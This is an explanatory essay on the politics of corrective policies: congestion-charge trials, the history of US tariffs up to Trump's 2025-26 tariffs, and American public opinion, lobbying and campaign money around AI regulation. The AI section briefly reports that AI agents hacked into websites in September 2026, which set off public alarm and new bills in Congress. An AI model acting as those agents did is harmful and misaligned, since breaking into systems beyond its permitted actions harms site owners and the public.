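Todd Cherry, Steffen Kallbekken and Stephan Kroll tested whether experience with a corrective tax increases support for it. They set up a laboratory market where each purchase imposed costs on other participants, then asked people to vote on a tax that would make the group better off. Letting some of them try the tax first increased support. Winning support through a real trial is harder, because in the laboratory participants can see what they earn after each round and nobody campaigns against the tax.

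Survey data from London suggest a related mistake. Voters who stood to gain more from the charge tended to support it less, possibly because people expect others to behave as they do. A driver who plans to pay and keep driving would then assume that most others will too, and underestimate how much traffic will fall. The finding depends on a model of who would gain, but it fits the jump in the share of Londoners who thought the charge was working.

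*The Political Economy of Congestion Pricing* (Yang, 2024) set out a plan to survey about 1,500 people before New York's congestion toll began and again afterward. Some received information about the toll's likely effects on traffic or transit use, or about how the revenue would be used. Cook and colleagues cite later papers by Yang and by Dreyfuss as evidence that opinion of the toll improved after it launched. Dreyfuss attributes the change to people's difficulty in foreseeing how others would respond.

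In the Swedish surveys, by contrast, support rose without a matching change in beliefs about traffic. The disagreement matters because if mistaken beliefs were the whole problem, a city could solve it by giving residents accurate information. In an experiment across seven European countries, telling people that congestion charges work raised acceptance by about 9 percent, and telling them that residents elsewhere had come to accept the charges raised it by about 7 percent. Both effects are small compared with the change in support in London or Stockholm. Naming a low price raised acceptance and naming a high one reduced it, which suggests that Hochul's cut from $15 to $9 probably helped.

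### What a trial needs

Someone must be able to start the trial before most people want it. In Stockholm that was a small party whose votes the government needed, and in London it was Ken Livingstone, a mayor with unusual powers. Timing matters too, because support tends to be lowest just before the start. Livingstone began charging more than a year before he faced reelection, so voters had time to get used to it. Hochul paused New York's toll, which was due to start four months before an election.

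The benefits must also appear before the trial ends, and people must be able to connect them with the policy. Traffic in Stockholm fell within days. A seven-month trial of a carbon tax would raise fuel prices just as quickly, but nobody would notice a difference in the climate. Regular rebates could give people a visible benefit, although many Canadians didn't notice theirs.

Finally, a trial has to be easy enough to end that people can believe a promise to stop it. Cameras are easy to switch off, but Manchester planned to borrow about £1.2 billion against its future charges to spend on public transportation, which would have made a trial impractical. Similar commitments protected the charges in Gothenburg and New York, so making a charge easy to end can also make it less durable. Stockholm avoided this conflict by running a trial with a fixed end date and committing the revenue to roads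 only after the referendum.

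## How the United States lowered its tariffs

American tariff cuts had no committed revenue to protect them, yet they lasted far longer than the congestion charges in Gothenburg and New York have so far. The average duty on taxed imports fell from 59 percent in 1932 to 13 percent in 1950, and tariffs then stayed low for about seven decades. Congress had let the president trade American cuts for foreign ones, which gave exporters a reason to defend the policy. In 2025, however, President Donald Trump raised tariffs to their highest level in nearly a century, using other powers that Congress had delegated.

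### Who pays for a tariff

A tariff is a tax on imports. Suppose foreign firms sell bicycles to Americans for $100 each, and the government adds a $20 tariff. If the imported bicycles then sell for $120, American manufacturers can charge $120 too.

| | No tariff | $20 tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **Price** | $100 | $120 |
| **Bicycles bought** | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| **Made in the United States** | 40,000 | 50,000 |
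| **Imported** | 60,000 | 40,000 |

Buyers lose $1.9 million, mostly because they pay more for the 90,000 bicycles they still buy. Manufacturers gain $900,000 and the treasury collects $800,000. The remaining $200,000 is waste. Half of it arises because American factories make some bicycles that would cost less to import, and half because some people go without a bicycle. Each buyer loses about $20, while a few manufacturers share $900,000, so the manufacturers are much more likely to lobby. Their workers may also oppose a tariff cut because of the uncertainty that Fernandez and Rodrik described.

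Economic theory allows for some useful tariffs. *Should We Tax Trade?* (Costinot and Werning, 2026) treats a useful tariff as a Pigouvian tax on imports. A large country's tariff may push down the prices that foreign sellers receive, so that foreigners pay part of it. A country might also tax imports to reduce carbon emissions abroad, which it cannot tax directly, or to pressure a hostile government.

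Other policies usually address domestic problems better than tariffs do. Costinot and Werning compare using a tariff for such problems to "acupuncture with a fork." If bicycle manufacturers develop skills that benefit other firms, for example, a subsidy rewards them without making bicycles more expensive.

Even the argument about foreign prices has weak support so far. Studies of the 2018 and 2019 tariffs found that American import prices rose by almost the full amount of the tariff, though Costinot and Werning note that these studies did not measure the effects on American export prices. Other countries can also retaliate. Costinot and Werning also cite an estimate that about a third of the variation in American tariffs reflects the extra weight that politicians give to particular industries and states.

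### The tariff of 1930

Herbert Hoover promised farmers higher tariffs during the 1928 presidential campaign. Import duties did little for the many farmers who grew crops for export. Once Congress began considering tariffs, other industries asked for protection too. Lowenstein, in a review of Douglas Irwin's *Peddling Protectionism*, describes members debating duties on clothes pins, silk hats and hempseed oil, in a bill that grew to nearly 200 pages. More than a thousand economists petitioned Hoover not to sign it, according to a passage from Irwin quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2018). The Senate passed the bill, which became known as the Smoot-Hawley Act, by 44 votes to 42, and Hoover signed it in June 1930.

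The bill grew because members traded votes, a practice called logrolling. Suppose three senators, each from a different state, each want a duty that would bring producers in their own state $5 million but cost buyers in each of the three states $2 million. Each duty would cost $6 million in total, more than it brings in, and on its own would lose by two votes to one. But if two senators support each other's duties, both pass, and each of their states gains $5 million and loses $4 million. The third state loses $4 million. If the third senator also obtains a duty, every state ends up $1 million worse off than with no duties.

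Historians disagree about how much vote trading mattered in 1930, because the final vote largely followed party lines. Irwin and Randall Kroszner's *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* therefore examined Senate votes on duties for particular goods. It found that senators responded to producers in their own states, and that senators whose states had unrelated interests formed coalitions to raise each other's duties. These trades took place while the bill was being written, so a party-line final vote does not rule them out. Barry Eichengreen's *The Political Economy of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* argued that the Depression's uneven impact produced a new protectionist coalition. The two accounts are compatible, since a coalition of different industries still needs a way to divide the benefits.

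### What Congress delegated in 1934

The Democrats, who won the presidency and Congress in 1932, had long favored lower tariffs, partly because their Southern base exported cotton. They could have passed a law cutting duties, as they did in 1913, but Republicans had reversed those cuts in 1922. Roosevelt's secretary of state, Cordell Hull, wanted agreements with other countries instead. Irwin (1997) argues in *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements* that the Depression's international reach led Congress to delegate its authority over tariffs. Other countries had raised their own tariffs, so an American cut alone would not reopen their markets. Fifteen months of bargaining over the 1930 Smoot-Hawley bill had also discredited the practice of setting tariffs in Congress. According to the Independent Institute, Smoot-Hawley remains the last full tariff schedule that Congress set directly.

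The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 changed the procedure in several steps:

1. Congress authorized the president, for three years, to negotiate trade agreements and change existing duties by up to 50 percent. The president could not move goods between the taxed and untaxed lists.
2. The president could lower a duty only as part of an agreement in which the other country also made concessions.
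3. The agreements took effect without a further vote. A treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, so a third of the senators could have blocked it.
4. The United States extended each cut to other countries that did not discriminate against American goods.
5. After three years, Congress had to decide by simple majority whether to renew the president's authority.

Suppose Argentina agreed to lower its duty on American cars if the United States lowered its duty on linseed. In 1930, American linseed growers would have lobbied hard for their duty, and carmakers would have had little reason to oppose it. Under the new law, a carmaker who wanted to sell in Argentina had to support the American cut. The growers also lost their best opportunity to trade votes, because members of Congress now voted on the whole program instead of on the linseed duty.

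The 50 percent limit reassured members who feared drastic cuts, but in 1945 Congress relaxed it by letting the president cut duties by up to half of their level at that time. A duty of 60 percent in 1934 could fall to 30 percent under the original limit and then to 15 percent under the new one. By 1940 the United States had agreements with about 20 countries. In 1947 it joined 22 others in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which made such bargaining multilateral.

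### How much the agreements lowered tariffs

The agreements explain only part of the decline in American tariffs. Most duties at the time were fixed amounts of money per pound, yard or item, so their percentage rates changed with prices. A 50-cent duty on a product that costs $1 to import is 50 percent. The same duty is about 75 percent if the price falls to 67 cents, and 25 percent if it rises to $2. Negotiators would have had to halve the duty to reach 25 percent at the original price.

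| Year | Average duty on taxed imports | Main influences since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 40% | |
| 1932 | 59% | Smoot-Hawley and falling prices |
| 1934 | 47% | Prices recovering, almost no agreements yet |
| 1939 | 37% | First agreements, some further rise in prices |
| 1950 | 13% | More agreements, and import prices that more than doubled |

Smoot-Hawley explains only part of the peak in 1932. According to a Cato Institute review of his book, Irwin argues that deflation would have raised tariffs as a share of import prices even without the act. Inflation later had the opposite effect. Irwin estimates that rising import prices lowered average tariffs more than negotiated cuts did between the early 1930s and the mid-1950s.

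Inflation lowered tariffs without a vote to cut them, but only because Congress left the duties alone. Congress could have written a new schedule to restore the old level of protection, as it had done several times before 1934. Part of the 1934 act's political achievement was that Congress didn't do this while inflation eroded the duties. Average tariffs alone cannot show how much of that restraint came from the act.

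### Why Republicans kept it

Nearly all Republicans in Congress voted against the 1934 act, and their 1936 platform promised to repeal it. In 1943 most of them voted to renew it. After winning control of Congress in 1946, they could have let the authority lapse, but they renewed it in 1948, though for only one year and with a new procedure to identify tariff cuts that might injure American producers. President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, later sought further renewals. Stockholm's center-right parties came to support the congestion charge in a similar way, but much faster.

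The political scientists Michael Bailey, Judith Goldstein and Barry Weingast credited the act's design for the lower tariffs in a 1997 article. The president answers to the whole country, so an industry concentrated in a few districts has less influence on the president than on Congress. The act also paired American tariff cuts with foreign ones, which made it easier to assemble a majority for freer trade. In their account, the act then helped exports grow, so more districts depended on them and more representatives had reason to renew the program.

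Irwin and Kroszner (1999), in *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in Securing Policy Change*, studied the Republicans' conversion and found little evidence that their ideology had changed. Republicans had become more sensitive to export interests, perhaps partly because of the act's structure. Irwin and Kroszner conclude that the conversion required both greater export opportunities and a procedure that helped exporters lobby. In a separate account, Irwin attributes the weakening of Republican opposition more to the economic changes of the Second World War than to the Depression. The war had devastated industry in Europe and Japan, so American manufacturers faced much less foreign competition.

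In *The Magic Bullet?* (1999), Michael Hiscox challenged the institutional explanation. Congress could have taken back its authority whenever the act came up for renewal, so the rules could not by themselves have restrained a protectionist majority. Support for the program also remained divided by party for years, which is hard to explain if the new rules quickly changed every member's incentives. Hiscox gave more credit to Democratic control of the government and to changes in the parties' supporters and in the economy.

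Hiscox's objection shows that the act needed a favorable majority, not that its design was unimportant. Congress made the 1913 cuts by statute, without foreign concessions, and they lasted only nine years. But the comparison is imperfect, because American industry was in a much stronger position in 1947 than in 1922. The war and the agreements expanded exports at about the same time, and studies of votes in Congress can only partly separate their effects. Irwin and Kroszner's combined explanation fits best, since exporters had more at stake after the war and the act gave them a reason to use their influence to lower American tariffs.

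### Compensation for workers

Exporters gained from the agreements, but workers in industries that competed with imports could lose their jobs. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for authority to make much larger tariff cuts. To win union support, he included Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered money and retraining to workers who lost jobs because of the cuts. The program paid 65 percent of a worker's previous wage, up to a limit, for as long as a year. The main union federation, the AFL-CIO, backed the bill.

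To qualify, workers had to show that a tariff concession was the major cause of the increased imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their job losses. The government approved no group of workers until 1969. By then unions were turning against freer trade, and their leaders came to call the program "burial insurance." The government had cut tariffs without delivering the compensation, which is close to the broken promise that Fernandez and Rodrik's theory predicts.

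Congress relaxed the conditions in 1974 and raised the payment to 70 percent of the previous wage. In 1980, when the car industry was cutting jobs, about half a million workers received payments, and spending reached $1.6 billion. The next year Congress cut the benefits sharply at President Ronald Reagan's request. Later versions of the program focused on retraining and offered wage insurance to some older workers who took lower-paid jobs.

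The program helped many of the people it reached. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to more lenient or stricter investigators, and found that those who received assistance earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years. Some evidence suggests the program also reduced political anger. Yotam Margalit found that President George W. Bush lost more votes in 2004 in places with more trade-related layoffs, but the loss was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for assistance. Neither result shows that the program won lasting support for lower tariffs, because a worker may punish an incumbent less and still want protection.

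Congress usually renewed the program together with trade agreements or the authority to negotiate them, as in 2002, 2011 and 2015. Once no new trade bill needed Democratic votes, the program was much less useful for winning them. Republicans wanted to pair its renewal with new negotiating authority, and the two parties didn't reach a deal. The Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers in July 2022, though workers in groups it had already approved could still receive benefits.

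### Chinese imports and elections

The program was small compared with the rise in imports from China after 1990. China's own economic reforms and its entry into the World Trade Organization contributed more to this rise than cuts in American tariffs did. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labor markets whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition, and attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. A later study that included effects on suppliers and other local businesses estimated that Chinese imports eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

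Many workers who lost these jobs did not move to growing regions, although simple models of trade had assumed they would. Autor and colleagues found that a $1,000 per worker increase in Chinese imports raised government payments to individuals by about $58 a person. Only 23 cents of this came from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Disability, retirement and medical programs paid much more.

These losses do not necessarily justify a large tariff. Costinot and Werning used estimates of how Chinese imports affected high and low wages to calculate the tariff a government should set to reduce inequality when it can also tax income. They got 0.07 percent, because large changes in imports had only modest effects on relative wages. They assumed that the government cares about how income is distributed but not about which people are rich or poor. Someone who wants to preserve factory jobs in a particular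 town might choose a higher tariff, though direct help for the town might still do more good.

Chinese imports seem to have hurt the politicians whom voters associated with free trade, who were not always from the same party. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that presidential votes shifted toward Republicans between 2000 and 2016 in places more exposed to these imports. In congressional elections, exposed areas with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Another group of economists, studying elections between 1992 and 2010, found that exposed counties had shifted toward Democrats, who were then more skeptical of trade.

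Voters may also reward a tariff that doesn't help them economically. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found that Trump's 2018 and 2019 tariffs did not noticeably raise employment in the protected industries. Foreign retaliation reduced jobs, mainly in farming, and federal aid to farmers offset only part of the loss. Yet residents of places with more protected industries became more likely to support Trump and other Republicans. Perhaps they valued a president who appeared to take their side, or expected the jobs to come later.

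### Raising tariffs without Congress

The 1934 act allowed the president to change tariffs only within limits and for a few years at a time. Congress also gave presidents other powers, meant for emergencies or disputes with particular countries, and most of these do not expire. Trump used these powers to impose tariffs on nearly every country. At the start of 2025 the average American tariff was about 2.5 percent, according to NCB Capital Markets' *U.S. Tariff Rates Will End 2025 Above 15.0%*, and by the end of the year it exceeded 15 percent.

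| Law | Legal basis and limits | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency, no mention of tariffs | Tariffs on most countries until February 2026 |
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | A balance-of-payments problem, up to 15% for 150 days | 10% on most imports, February to July 2026 |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | An investigation into unfair practices, no fixed maximum | 10% or 12.5% on most imports since July 2026, with more proposed |
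| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | Discrimination against American trade, up to 50% | Tariffs on Canadian goods |

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 emergency law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion by March 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). The government also had to repay importers nearly $200 billion (Talking Points Memo, *‘It’s Really Hard to See How Trump’s Tariff Regime Survives’*).

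After the ruling took away one tariff power, Trump used others. The temporary tariff under Section 122 began within days, and the Section 301 tariffs replaced it when it expired on July 24. The government justified the Section 301 tariffs by arguing that trading partners had not done enough to stop imports made with forced labor. CRFB's *Section 301 & 338 Tariffs* estimated that the replacements would recover less than 60 percent of the lost revenue. A group of small businesses is challenging the forced-labor tariffs in the Court of International Trade, arguing that the government's report does not meet the law's requirements (Law360, *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*). Section 338, which Trump used against Canada, is part of Smoot-Hawley, and no earlier president had used it (Lawder 2026, *Democrats gain influence over trade agenda*).

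On November 25 the administration proposed further Section 301 tariffs of 15 to 35 percent on China, the European Union, Taiwan and 11 other countries. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) reports that the tariffs could cover about three-fifths of American imports but are unlikely to take effect before February. The proposal exempts semiconductors and other high-tech goods from Taiwan and South Korea that American companies need for AI data centers. Companies still seek special treatment, as they did in 1930, but now mainly from the executive branch. Lawder quotes a trade adviser who expects Democrats to investigate the influence of big companies on tariff exemptions.

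Rainey (2026), in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*, reports that the Tax Foundation puts the average tariff at 12 percent and expects the new measures to raise it above 14 percent. The credit rating agency Fitch estimated only 7.4 percent in July, accounting for changes in what Americans import and from where. York and Durante, economists at the Tax Foundation, estimate that the tariffs will cost the average household $840 in 2026, down from $1,000 in 2025.

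Congress would find these powers hard to take back. Under the original emergency law, it could end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions in that way, so Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026 after a campaign dominated by the cost of living, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even on the highest early estimate of their majority that Lawder reports, they would need 32 House Republicans and at least 11 Republican senators. A president can therefore keep a tariff in force with the support of just over a third of either house, and the same risk applies to powers delegated to an AI regulator.

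The exporters who helped preserve low tariffs had less influence over this process. They had mattered most when Congress voted on renewing the trade program, and Trump did not need such a vote. Retaliation might have given them more reason to protest, but in 2025 most trading partners other than China and Canada did not retaliate. Dozens of countries made concessions under threat of even higher American tariffs, whereas American negotiators in the 1930s had offered tariff cuts in exchange for concessions.

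Party politics may not quickly reverse the tariffs either. President Joe Biden kept Trump's first-term tariffs on China and added to them, and some Democrats support the current ones. After the election, many Republicans said they were open to reconsidering some tariffs, according to PBS News' *Republicans rethink tariffs, giving Democrats an opening to challenge Trump* (2026). Section 301 tariffs end after four years unless an industry that benefits from them asks to extend them. American manufacturers did so in 2022, and the tariffs on China stayed.

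## Who supports and who opposes rules on AI

A majority usually opposed carbon taxes and congestion charges when governments introduced them. Rules on AI start with majority support, at least in American polls, yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main proposals for regulating frontier models. The organized opposition is a small number of very rich companies and investors, and President Trump agrees with their main arguments.

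### What Americans say about AI

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent of them thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five other random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The table shows three of these five surveys alongside the AP-NORC result.

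| Survey (2026) | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm |
| Pew, June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 8% say too slowly |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society | 2% call it "extremely good" |

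The size of the gap depends partly on which answers a survey offers. Pew included a middle option, which 37 percent chose. But the gap has also grown within Pew's own surveys, where about twice as many people were mainly concerned as mainly excited in 2021, and more than five times as many by 2026.

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. A person can be somewhat concerned about an unlikely event, so these answers do not mean that most Americans expect a catastrophe. Across 37 countries, however, optimism about AI outweighs concern, although worry is high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

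### Support for rules, and for which rules

Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI and also that they want more regulation of it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66 percent in favor of more regulation in October and 12 percent in favor of less. Majorities of both Democrats (74 percent) and Republicans (61 percent) wanted more.

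Questions about particular rules get similar answers. In June 2026, 86 percent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In a January 2025 poll by the same institute, cited by the consumer group Public Citizen, 73 percent supported safety requirements together with approval by a government board before release, which is close to licensing. Support did not differ by party. The institute campaigns on AI safety, but a pollster without that interest got a comparable result. In a Harvard/Harris poll reported by MediaPost (2026), 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI.

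Each of these questions describes one attractive proposal without mentioning its cost, and none asks people to choose between liability, a tax and a license. Washington State's carbon fee led by 14 points in a poll a month before it lost by 13. No AI rule has yet faced a campaign like the one against that fee.

People also agree less about who should regulate AI. A December 2025 Fox News poll found voters split between the tech industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry. A bill has to name a regulator, and some people who want regulation in general will dislike the choice.

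A Politico poll did include costs in one AI question, although it concerned data centers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37 percent of respondents would support a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if their energy bill would rise by $5 a month, and to 12 percent at $50. This sensitivity to cost currently hurts the industry, because the cost comes from building data centers. The same sensitivity would reduce support for any AI tax that people could see on a bill.

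### How voters rank the issue

In May 2026, 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Respondents can call an issue urgent without weighing it against others, so rankings are more informative. Navigator Research found AI well short of the top, behind inflation and the economy. But the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

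Politicians are preparing for AI to matter more. The AI policy news site Transformer headlined its 2028 presidential election poll with the finding that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. In the same series, *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker 2026) describes clear dividing lines among the front-runners. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is certain that AI will be the top issue (*Lehane 2026, Special Edition*).

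Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. Republicans had a small edge in a September New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, people were most likely to see no difference on AI regulation.

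Democrats are still more worried about AI than Republicans. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. The party gap over carbon pricing was much wider, at 68 points in Saskatchewan, and that kind of division was the main reason Canada ended its consumer carbon charge. If Republican voters start to follow Trump on AI, the rules could lose the cross-party support that would make them last.

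### Campaign money and the coalition against it

Legislators have little to fear from voters who want AI rules but care more about grocery prices. The companies that would have to obey the rules care about them a great deal. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, with much of it coming from these companies. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Lobbying budgets are much smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each spent about $3 million at the federal level in 2025.

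The $180 million includes money from opposing sides. The largest network, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It wants a single, light federal standard. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such committees as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found that committees from both sides were also active in state races.

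Some of the AI industry's campaign ads did not mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA," while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior." The donors presumably did not expect voters to like their position on AI, or the ads would have mentioned it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that by late October the committees were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

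The election results are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Democrats won both houses after a campaign about the cost of living, and a committee that backs likely winners in both parties can claim many victories without changing the outcome of any race. The spending may work mainly as a warning to legislators who have not yet taken a position. Taking the money now also carries a political risk, at least among Democrats. In a Hart Research poll presented by a group that favors AI regulation, 83 percent of 3,011 likely primary voters in six early states wanted the party's next nominee to refuse it, as Park (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24.

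Supporters of regulation have less money but a wide coalition. On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals signed a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government instead of the companies. They also opposed preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, where it would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Olson's theory predicts that a large public will struggle to organize in this way, but philanthropists have eased the problem by funding several of the groups.

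### Why some developers ask for rules

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in September, leaders of frontier AI companies joined the calls for a slowdown. Trump asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

Competition can lead an AI company to sincerely support a rule that it wouldn't follow voluntarily. Suppose that testing a model for three months would save each of two rival developers an expected $500 million in accident costs, but that a developer would lose $2 billion in sales if its rival released first. Neither will test alone. If a law makes both of them test, neither loses customers to the other, and both come out ahead as long as the delay itself costs each less than $500 million.

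A less flattering explanation for AI companies' support of regulation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on compliance, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage for large companies by exempting small developers, but large companies could still gain from a weak federal law that overrode stricter state ones.

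It is hard to tell from a company's public statements whether it supports a rule on principle or out of self-interest. BP, for example, said it supported a carbon tax while paying to defeat Washington State's carbon fee. A company's spending and the terms it accepts, such as outside audits, penalties and room for stricter state laws, are better evidence. Anthropic's $20 million is stronger evidence than a speech, but Anthropic also sells itself as the safer company and might do well under strict rules. Both motives can be present, and a self-interested company may support a good rule. The economist Bruce Yandle's standard example is the ban on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it brought them customers.

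### Who would pay, compared with a carbon tax

Safety rules for frontier developers fall under what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics, because a few companies bear the costs and the public shares the benefits. The events of September 2026 closely fit his description. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears after AI agents hacked into websites. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that several new bipartisan efforts appeared and older bills revived within a week. But Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a recess that ran past Election Day. Such a delay helps opponents if public attention fades. Rich companies now finance both sides, so the politics has begun to look like a fight between interest groups.

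Other AI policies would distribute the costs differently. A tax on every use of AI would fall on millions of people, so it would be much more like a carbon tax.

| | Carbon tax | Safety rules for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible household cost** | A higher price at every fill-up | Almost none |
| **Number of payers** | Millions of drivers and households | Perhaps a dozen companies |
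| **Speed of change** | The harm from a ton changes slowly | Models can outgrow a rule within a year or two |
| **Foreign competition** | A threat to some industries, such as steel | A threat to the whole regulated industry |

The first two rows favor AI rules. If five developers each spent $100 million a year on compliance and passed it all on to America's roughly 130 million households, each household would pay about $4 a year. Washington's carbon measures would have cost $266 a person. Delaying useful products might do more harm than the added expense, but people seldom miss a product they have never seen.

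AI changes quickly, which makes it harder to write a lasting rule for AI than for carbon emissions. A government can set a carbon tax to rise for decades, but a rule that defines dangerous AI models by today's methods will soon cover the wrong ones. Congress can let an agency update the rule, though a later president could use the same power to gut it.

### The argument about China

Opponents of AI rules often argue that China will take the lead if American companies slow down. Johnson similarly argued that Congress should not "smother American innovation." Trump, who called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, wrote that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. China does regulate AI, for example by requiring security assessments of public chatbots, though with particular attention to political content.

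Most voters do not rank the race with China first. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high government priority, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In a poll that Time reported in 2024, 75 percent of each party favored a careful approach, but the pollsters described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. None of the pollsters asked people to suppose that caution would make the United States lose its lead.

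How much a rule would shrink America's lead over China depends on how the rule works. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a safety review takes two months. If developers can work on the next model during the review, every release comes two months later, and the lead shrinks once, to four months. If they must wait for approval before starting the next model, each generation adds another two months of delay, and the lead is gone after three generations. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against rules that stop developers from starting the next model than against rules that don't, and it is weak against a requirement to publish a safety plan.

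Under carbon pricing, governments give industries exposed to foreign competition free permits or lower rates. They cannot do the same for AI, because the companies that compete most directly with China are the ones whose models the rules are meant to make safe. A rule can cover Chinese models sold in the United States, which protects American companies in their home market but does not restrain development in China.

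### How far the climate comparison goes

Several writers have drawn lessons for AI from climate policy. An article in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, starts from the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong action even when nobody can estimate that chance well. It describes AI as "climate change on steroids" because the worst outcomes might arrive within years instead of decades. It bases its practical advice on energy projects, which local people accept more readily when they bring jobs and tax revenue. It cites a report that found local opposition had stopped or delayed about $156 billion of data center investment. The article also warns that good AI policies could go unused, as carbon prices have at the federal level.

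The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that climate progress came mostly from a patchwork of standards, subsidies and mandates, while carbon pricing proved hard to enact. It predicts the same for AI, but also lists places where the analogy fails.

Measurement is the most important of these for economists. Officials can count tons of carbon dioxide, although estimates of the harm per ton have differed by a factor of ten. AI risk has no comparable unit, so a Pigouvian tax on it would have no obvious base. Safe AI will also probably never become cheaper than unsafe AI, according to the essay, whereas solar power came to undercut coal. That removes much of the appeal of policy sequencing, which relies on a growing clean industry to lobby for stricter rules. Success would also be hard to see because it would consist largely of disasters that did not happen,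 whereas drivers in Stockholm could see the shorter queues.

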